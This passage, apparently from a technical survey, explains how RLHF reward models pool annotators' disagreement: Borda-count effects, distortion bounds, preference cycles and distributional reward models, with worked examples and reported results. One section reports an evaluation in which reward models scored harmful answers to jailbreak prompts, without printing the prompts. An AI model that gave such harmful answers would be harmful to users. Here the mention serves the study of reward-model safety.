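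These proportions remain uncertain because preference datasets rarely include two judgements of the same response by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, but without repeated judgements they can't show how many dissenters would disagree with the majority a second time.

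## What a single score does with pooled disagreement

When annotators disagree about which of two exercise plans is better, the dataset rarely records why, but the reward model still has to give each plan one number. Training therefore merges many people's preferences into one ranking. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that a pooled Bradley-Terry score can act as a hidden social welfare function, which is a rule for turning individual preferences into a ranking for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the rule that this score follows.

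### The Borda count

In an election by Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. The version for pairwise comparisons is an average. Write p(a, b) for the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b, and set p(a, a) to one half. With n responses:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), summed over all responses b

A response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random. If the developer samples pairs uniformly, has unlimited votes and lets the reward model give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

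The proof is short. Training settles where the slope of the loss is zero for every score, which for response a means:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a against the whole field, and the right side is n times its Borda count. The left side rises with r(a) and has the same form for every response, so a higher score always goes with a higher Borda count. (A small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when votes are unanimous, doesn't change the order.)

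One of the paper's examples, with names for the plans added here, shows how this can go wrong. In it, users always choose the plan they value more, and everyone who values the gym programme at 10 values the home sessions at 3.

| | Value to users | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programme | 10 to 60%, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Home sessions | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
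| Daily walk | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The gym programme has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer the home sessions to the walk, and that large margin gives the home sessions the highest score. If the developer had left out the walk, the gym programme would have scored 0.41 higher than the home sessions. With the walk included, it scores 0.15 lower. With a drift penalty of 0.1, optimal reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the home sessions relative to the gym programme by about four.

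Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and with two responses the Borda order is the majority's choice. A third response can still matter indirectly because a reward model generalizes across prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this generalization, so it is only a guide to how real reward models behave.

### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from richer families, most of the feedback will be against mentioning it.

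Suppose that the information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for everyone else, because reading it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% of users vote for it, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. With a drift penalty of 0.1, optimal training would divide the odds of mentioning the grant by about a million. Training would have the same effect if the information were worth 1,000 to the poorer students, because their votes would be the same.

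Noisier choices would bring the gap closer to the true average. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with these values, the poorer students nearly always vote for the grant and the others vote for it 27% of the time. The share in favour rises to 42% and the gap shrinks to −0.34. If all the values were a tenth as large, the share would be 53% and the gap 0.10, close to the true average, which would then be 0.12. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when preferences are weak, averaging people's choices is nearly the same as averaging their values.

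Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the pooled score ranks responses by average value, even if each person's choices are perfectly reliable. Hidden context can move each response's value above or below its average. These deviations must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution, and small differences between them must be possible. Ordinary random misjudgement might satisfy this condition, but the grant case doesn't, because family income changes the value of the grant information far more than the value of, say, essay advice.

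No training method can fix the problem in general from anonymous comparisons. The proof uses two populations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method must give the same ranking for both and will be wrong about one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to people who choose with some randomness, including those who follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

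### How much value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average value users can lose. In its model, each user values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k measures how reliably people choose what they value more, and is unrelated to the drift penalty β. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users could get half of what was possible.

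With one comparison per user and many responses to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special response, while the majority votes against it only 61% of the time. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits about 50–50. The special response therefore can't be identified from the votes, even though its average value is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

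Ranking by Borda count has a distortion of at most D², or 5.5 in this example. Its exact worst-case distortion is unknown but exceeds D. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves a distortion of D. It predicts which response in each pair would win, then looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, so it doesn't assign each response a single score.

Those figures for Borda assume that training may move the language model as far as it likes. Once developers limit the drift, ordinary RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in k. The construction that Gölz and colleagues use has three responses, and these numbers follow it with k at 4.6:

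| | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average value | Share preferring it to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Response C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

In a direct vote, 70% of users would prefer A to B. But if C makes up 99% of the sampled responses, nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which both lose heavily. B loses slightly less heavily, so it gets the higher score. This would be harmless if the language model could produce C. But if C is very rare in the model's starting output and the drift limit keeps it rare, the model is left with A and B, and it produces B, which is worth a fifth as much as A.

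That requires an unusual dataset, in which a response that the language model rarely writes appears often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, but they show that the distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Chatbot Arena also fits Bradley-Terry scores, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often, so they warn that its ranking may be distorted too.

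### The effect of which pairs people see

The Borda count averages over a response's rivals, so it depends on how often each rival appears, even with unlimited votes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. One group values responses X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average value, 5 compared with 4.5 for X. X and Y split the vote almost evenly, but X beats Z in 57% of votes, while Y beats Z in 52%. If X and Y are sampled equally often, Y gets the highest Borda count when Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but X does when Z makes up 4%.

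To test whether this happens outside constructed examples, they used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses and estimating how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often the options appeared could have altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could have altered the winner. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The second most negative answer ranked first by Borda count, even though it was only each group's second or third choice and the most negative answer had the highest average value.

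The survey evidence is indirect. Respondents picked one answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the values depend on an assumed formula for how people choose. Four-fifths of the rankings also remain unchanged. Still, developers decide which responses to sample based on cost and convenience, and those decisions shouldn't affect the preferences the reward model infers.

### Guarantees for each group

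An average over all users can be high while one group does badly, and the bound for Nash learning covers only the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this bound to many groups at once. A user can belong to several groups, such as beginners and people with knee injuries. The paper's algorithm trains one language model that takes a user's group memberships as input. With enough data, the model's distortion is at most D for every group, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group.

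The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. The guarantee improves when a group's members want the same thing. If nearly all of them share a favourite response and the drift limit allows it, their distortion approaches 1. If the groups are unrelated to preferences, D remains the best possible guarantee.

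In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the value of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't test whether real choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer must also know the groups in advance and observe each user's memberships. (Inferring groups that nobody recorded is a separate problem.)

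### Majorities that go round in a circle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose that three equally large groups rank the exercise plans as follows:

- gym programme, home sessions, daily walk
- home sessions, daily walk, gym programme
- daily walk, gym programme, home sessions

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer the gym programme to the home sessions, two-thirds prefer the home sessions to the walk, and two-thirds prefer the walk to the gym programme. No single set of scores can match all three majorities, because the gym programme would have to score both above and below the walk.

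If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every plan the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 vote on each pair, as if everyone were indifferent. If nobody compares the walk with the gym programme, the other two pairs each produce a score gap of 0.69. The reward model then ranks the gym programme first and predicts that 80% of people would prefer it to the walk, although only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would put a different plan first.

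A model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner can represent the cycle. Nash learning could then settle on offering each plan a third of the time. But such a model has more to learn, because it can't use the result of one comparison to work out another. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) bounds the largest error in any predicted vote share in a simple case where a single score does explain everyone's choices. The bound for the pairwise model is larger than the bound for the single-score model by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of responses.

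With 100 votes on every pair and 95% confidence, their formulas give these bounds:

| Number of responses | Single score | Separate estimate for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

These are only upper limits on the error, and the comparison favours the single score by assuming that it is correct. In the cycle above, the single score is wrong by 0.17 on every pair, and more votes would not reduce that error. A developer with few votes per pair may still prefer the single score, since a mild cycle could do less harm than the extra noise.

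### Keeping one score but softening it

Soft labels are the simplest way to record how divided people were while keeping a single score, but they solve none of the problems described so far. The Borda theorem already assumes this kind of data, because p(a, b) is a vote share.

Majority labels implement a different voting rule. The proof of the theorem works for any numbers p(a, b) and p(b, a) that add up to 1, so it also covers these labels. If the developer replaces 60% with 1 and 40% with 0, the Borda count becomes a count of how many rivals a response beats by majority, known as Copeland's rule. Hard labels can give a better ranking, as in the first example, where they would put the gym programme on top, which happens to be right. In the student-grant case, the majority would still determine the ranking, and the gap would be much more negative than −1.39.

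Another method changes the loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the reward gap before computing the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m), where m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

Here n is the number of votes. The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 0 for an even split. A unanimous pair therefore needs a gap of 4 to reach the same low loss that an evenly split pair reaches at a gap of 3.

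The disputed pair's gap shrinks only relative to the unanimous pair's. When the margin is 0, the formula is the ordinary loss, which still falls as the recorded winner's lead grows. A soft label would instead set the target gap to zero. Entering all ten votes of a 6–4 split with a margin of 0.2 even raises the best-fitting gap slightly, from 0.41 to 0.45.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training pair and computed the margins from those votes. To test the result, they took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three people to guess how many out of ten others would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be right, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single right answer, it stayed at 0.80. Results varied by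 dataset, with a gain from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM and small losses on two others.

A correlation of about 0.6 from 106 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the gain, and each dataset contributed only 25 pairs. The votes are also ten answers from one language model, which vary because of random sampling, and that variation needn't resemble variation between people.

Even real votes wouldn't solve the main problem, because neither a margin nor a soft label shows why people disagreed. In the student-grant case, the developer should reverse the gap, but both methods can at most shrink it.

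A single score can recover the average reward gap across user types if we know which types voted. Shirali and colleagues suppose that one member of every type votes on each pair. Their method keeps only the unanimous results, which is a serious drawback because it discards all the others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of the individual odds. The logarithm of those odds is therefore the sum of the voters' reward gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

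For the student grant, the gaps in a panel of one poorer student and four richer ones average (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2, which is correct. But such a panel would agree only about 0.5% of the time, so the developer would discard 199 of every 200 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that recovers the right answer must discard every panel that disagrees.

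They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF pairs with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous votes. The simulation kept drawing new votes on each pair until the panel agreed, so the result doesn't reflect how many votes unanimous labels would require. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

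### What can be said for Borda

The Borda count has a reasonable principle behind it, even though it looks careless about people's needs in the student-grant case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. Someone who finds a plan better than nine-tenths of the alternatives contributes 0.9 to the average, however strongly they feel. This protects the majority from a small group with extreme preferences, and they warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Scoring by average value would have led the chatbot to mention the grant, but it would also let such a group control answers on a topic that most people care about only mildly.

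Borda also suits the data developers have, because pairwise votes are enough to determine its winner. Among voting rules that award points by position, this is true only of Borda and rescaled versions of it. For example, pairwise votes can't determine the winner under a rule that awards one point for each first place and nothing otherwise. Suppose two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair splits 1–1, and B and C tie for the win. If the rankings were instead A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still split 1–1, but A and C would tie.

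A single score tends to favour compromises, which Shirali and colleagues count as a fault. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda count but the lowest average value. With the values they chose, medium beats each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%, so the reward model would score it only slightly higher. A length that nobody hates is also a defensible choice if a chatbot has to give everyone the same summary.

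Average value is not a neutral standard either. Someone has to decide that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1, and that can't be learned from preference comparisons. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average partly because some fairer-sounding rules are impossible to apply. For example, a developer can't use comparisons to work out how to help the worst-off user, because adding 10 to all of one person's scores leaves their choices unchanged but can change who counts as worst off. They accept that choosing a rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

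Even with this defence, Borda rewards dishonesty. Suppose three annotators rank the gym programme first, the home sessions second and the walk third, while two others swap the first two. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the gym programme wins by 8 to 7. If the two dissenters claim to prefer the walk to the gym programme, the gym programme loses two points and the home sessions win by 7 to 6. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, and they rarely know which other pairs people will see. Users who want to change how a public chatbot treats a political subject have more reason, and giving a thumbs-down takes little effort.

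## Rewards represented as probability distributions

A *distributional reward model* outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response instead of one number, so it can show when people disagree. Suppose one response suggests home exercise sessions and another suggests a gym programme. People rate the home sessions at about 3 out of 5, while the gym programme gets 5 from some and 1 from others. A single score for each response can rank the two plans, but it can't show that only the gym programme divides people.

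### Two kinds of distribution

The *mean-and-variance model* gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats its score as a draw from a normal distribution with those values. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is the chance that a draw for A exceeds an independent draw for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and it replaces the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss on a pair is the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. Thurstone proposed this account of human choice in 1927, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023 under the name *distributional preference learning*.

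If the rewards for responses A and B are independent and normally distributed, with A's mean higher by 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, A is preferred with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. With the same means but standard deviations of 3, the probability drops to Φ(1/√18), or 0.59. The Bradley-Terry model could represent that 59% probability only by reducing the reward gap to about 0.4.

A close vote on one pair can come from a small gap between mean rewards or from a wide spread. Comparisons with several rivals can help distinguish the two, because votes on a divisive response, whose reward has a wide spread, depend less on the rival. If each rival's reward has a standard deviation of 1, a response with the same deviation wins 92% of votes against a rival whose mean is 2 points lower and 8% against one whose mean is 2 points higher. A response with a deviation of 3 wins 74% and 26%.

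The *categorical model* uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each response a probability for every score on the list. Its prediction adds up all the combinations:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(u) × p_B(v) × w(u, v)

Here w is 1 if u is greater than v, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise, and the loss is again the negative logarithm. If the gym programme scores 5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, and the home sessions always score 3, the gym programme wins 60% of votes. A normal distribution with the gym programme's mean would peak at 3.4, even though the programme only ever scores 1 or 5.

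Real ratings may often split into camps like this. Wang and colleagues found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2 had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model turns random noise into a score, and repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters are therefore weak evidence that people are divided.

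Both the mean-and-variance model and the categorical model draw each response's score independently, which is a problem when the responses are similar. Suppose the developer makes a slightly better gym programme, worth 5.5 to the people who gave the original 5, and 1.5 to the people who gave it 1. Everyone prefers the new version, but the categorical model predicts that only 76% will, because it sometimes compares a gym-lover's score for the old version with a gym-hater's score for the new one.

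### Disagreement and scarce data

A wide distribution can reflect disagreement among people rather than a lack of data. If six of ten annotators choose plan A, the true share could easily be 50% or 70%, and more votes would narrow the range. If 6,000 of 10,000 choose A, the true share is almost certainly close to 60%, but people are just as divided. Distributional preference learning is meant to measure this division, which remains even with more votes.

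To estimate uncertainty due to scarce data, developers often train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random settings, and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating this uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and found that none was consistently best. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. In an ensemble, two models can give the same result for every comparison while their scores differ by five points, and this difference would be mistaken for high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* prevents this by adding a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero.

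A developer can measure both the reward model's uncertainty and the disagreement among annotators when several people judge the same item. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the first from variation across an ensemble and the second from variation across annotators. A mean-and-variance model trained on one vote per pair separates the two less well. Its predicted spread, s, can reflect anything that makes votes hard to predict from the text, including careless clicks, and nothing forces s to be large on unfamiliar text.

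Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty that comes from scarce data, but it won't settle disagreement between people, so the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow.

### Mixed instructions in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF was a convenient test for hidden context because Anthropic's annotators had followed two sets of instructions. They chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without indicating which instructions applied to each comparison.

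They measured the effect with explained variance, r². This is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². A value of 1 would mean that the text accounts for all the variation in scores. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two mixed together. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture therefore showed up as a lower r² in both models. But the categorical model also had an r² of 0.53 on the harmlessness labels alone, so a low value is hard to interpret without a similar dataset for comparison.

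The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
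|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

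The 0.01 quantile is the score that a response would exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is about μ − 2.326s. A harmful but useful answer scores well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its distribution is wide. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2, its 0.01 quantile is −2.65. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 0.01 quantile of −0.16, so it ranks higher by this measure.

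Switching from a single score to the categorical model's low quantile cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%. The distribution alone didn't help, since both distributional models did worse than the single score when they used the mean. The experiment tested only how the reward models ranked answers, not a chatbot trained on them. In this dataset, a developer could have told the reward model which instruction applied. The low quantile is more useful when nobody recorded how the annotators' criteria differed, for instance because they interpreted the same instruction in different ways.

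### Learning from every annotator's label

The 2023 loss uses only the winner of each comparison. In the 2025 version of their study, Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on all the annotators' labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including ties and the strength of each preference. They subtracted the reward drawn for B from the reward drawn for A and divided the possible differences into ranges. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one of 1.5 or more is a significant preference for A. Negative differences indicate a preference for B, with the same cut-offs.

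For a mean gap of 1 and independent draws, this gives the following probabilities:

| Label | Both deviations 1 | Both deviations 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| A slightly better | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Tie | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| B slightly better | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| B significantly better | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Training moves the predicted share for each label toward the share of annotators who chose it. Strong preferences in both directions therefore suggest a wide spread, while ties and slight preferences suggest a narrow one.

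Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two scores are drawn independently during training. They subtracted 2ρs_As_B from the variance of the difference, where ρ is the correlation between them. With both standard deviations at 3, a correlation of 0.9 raises A's chance of winning from 0.59 to 0.77. They set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who reported a tie. That works for responses people find equally good, but not for the improved gym programme, because everyone prefers the new version and nobody reports a tie.

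The new model chose the annotators' preferred response about as often as a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% versus 66.3% on MultiPref, and 68.4% versus 68.3% on HelpSteer2). The researchers identified disputed pairs by looking for responses whose reward distributions had similar means and large standard deviations. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair ranks as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

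| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2025 loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

These are improvements on single scores, but detection is still poor. With an AUROC of 0.615, a cut-off that flags 10% of agreed pairs would catch only 19% of disputed ones, assuming the model's dispute scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Strongly disputed pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, so about four in five flagged pairs would be false alarms. The classifier did best, perhaps because it learned from people's ratings of individual responses instead of inferring scores from comparisons.

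A weak detector can still help people decide what to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. They found 21 disputes over whether to comply or refuse and eight underspecified prompts. They didn't report the counts for 50 random prompts for comparison.

### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

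The mean-and-variance model's predictions stay the same if every mean and standard deviation triples. For example, A has a 76% chance of beating B whether their means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 3 and 0 with standard deviations of 3. Fang and colleagues prove that means and variances are therefore not identifiable from comparisons, however many votes there are. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

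The problem is worse when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The multiplier and the constant can then differ between prompts, so a deviation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another needn't mean that people are more divided over the first. The r² values from HH-RLHF have the same weakness, because they depend on comparing mean scores across prompts. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs fix the scale, since tripling every reward would produce fewer ties, but they don't fix the zero point.

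In May 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed fixing both with two quality thresholds. As well as comparing responses, annotators would say whether each one passes a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an exercise plan passes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. Then z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.52. The standard deviation is 2/1.81, or 1.11, and the mean is −1 + 1.11 × 1.28, or 0.42. No other normal distribution gives those two probabilities. One threshold would not be enough to determine the distribution, because a higher mean with a larger standard deviation could give the same chance of passing.

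During training, each response is labeled bad, normal or good according to which thresholds its score passes, and the model's loss on that label is added to its loss on comparisons. In simulations where the labels came from random draws from each response's true score distribution, the method recovered the means and standard deviations of those distributions.

For the experiments on real preference data, AI models provided the threshold labels. One set came from a Skywork reward model, and two came from DeepSeek language models that rated each response on six qualities. Fang and colleagues put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores.

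The extra threshold labels usually improved accuracy. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% with the plain mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. On PPE-P, however, the version with labels from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, the plain version scored 88.2% on RewardBench, and the versions with threshold labels scored between 87.6% and 88.8%.

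The new models may have improved by learning from a better model rather than because the variance was identified. The Skywork model that supplied labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and none of the models they were compared with received the same labels. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because one model trained with the smaller DeepSeek model's labels reached 83.8%, while the scores those labels were based on reached only 81.7%.

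A more fundamental problem is that one AI verdict per response doesn't show how far people differ. In the worked example, 90% of people think the plan passes the low bar and 30% think it passes the high one, and that difference reveals the spread of opinion. A fixed AI score gives a response the same label every time. It can help set the scale, but s may partly measure how hard the AI's verdict is to predict. Asking several people whether each response passes would test the method properly.

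### Ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains a distribution from a language model without adding a new output layer. The model reads a prompt and a response and assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become a distribution over ratings. *Ordinal* means that the ratings have an order. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating is strictly higher:

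P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ p_chosen(u) × p_rejected(v), summed over all u > v

Suppose the chosen response gets a rating of 6 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.7, while the rejected response gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. The chosen response wins with probability 0.6, loses with probability 0.12 and ties with probability 0.28. The 2023 categorical model would add half the tie probability to the win probability and predict a 0.74 chance that the chosen response is preferred. The newer loss counts equal ratings as a failure, so training pushes the two distributions apart even when people consider the responses equally good.

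The method also accepts labels of bad, normal and good, which shift a response's probability towards ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. A rating of 8 is then meant to indicate that a response is good, not only that it is better than the one it was compared with. This would help a developer who wants to keep only responses above a fixed standard.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the benchmarks. Adding quality labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. An AI model produced most of those labels, with simple manual correction, and the paper suggests that errors in them explain the inconsistency. On role-playing conversations with more careful human labels, the average score rose from 64.3% to 65.4%, or from 68.1% to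 70.2% when the training data also included general comparisons.

The paper argues that its reward distributions can represent disagreement between annotators because a distribution can have more than one peak. Its main experiments measure accuracy and calibration, but they don't test whether the peaks match people's opinions. The loss pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. When each pair has only one recorded winner, a wide distribution may only mean that the model can't predict which response people will choose.

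### A small set of reward models

Several complete reward models, each with its own ranking, can also represent disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of models *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair A and B, the total weight of the models that rank A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. For the 6–4 vote on the exercise plans, a model with weight 0.6 could rank plan A higher and a model with weight 0.4 could rank plan B higher.

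This avoids the problem with independent draws because each model scores both responses. A model that gives gym programmes high scores and one that gives them low scores can both rank the improved programme above the original, so together they correctly predict a unanimous vote.

The set of reward models can be fairly small if approximate calibration is enough. In an opinion poll, a random sample of k people estimates a vote share with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 people are enough for an error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that, similarly, a number of reward models proportional to 1 divided by the permitted error is enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

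Many different sets of models can fit the same votes, since anonymous comparisons don't reveal who holds which combination of preferences. The models therefore represent possible points of view rather than those of real groups. The researchers also prove a limit on how much calibration worsens when a developer drops models with extreme preferences, although an unusual view isn't necessarily a bad one.

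In practice, they train the models one at a time. The first learns from soft labels. Each later model learns from the difference between the actual vote shares and those predicted by the existing set, and they then recalculate the weights. They tested this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model that always agrees with the majority.

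That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. On a 6–4 vote for A, a model that always gives the majority's choice 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model could predict 60% and have no error on that pair. Halpern and colleagues' choice of benchmark makes sense if optimisation will turn a small lead into a near-certain win, but beating it doesn't show that several models predict votes better than one well-calibrated model. The models in each set also ranked new responses differently from each other, which could reflect distinct preferences, but weakly trained models would also disagree by chance.

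### How a policy should use the spread

The simplest way to use the spread is to score responses by μ − λs, where λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. This makes sense when the spread comes from scarce data, because a high mean may be an error that reinforcement learning would exploit. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning with this kind of caution was less likely to leave a language model worse than it started. The benefit shrank when the variances were more alike. If every response has the same s, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and the ranking doesn't change.

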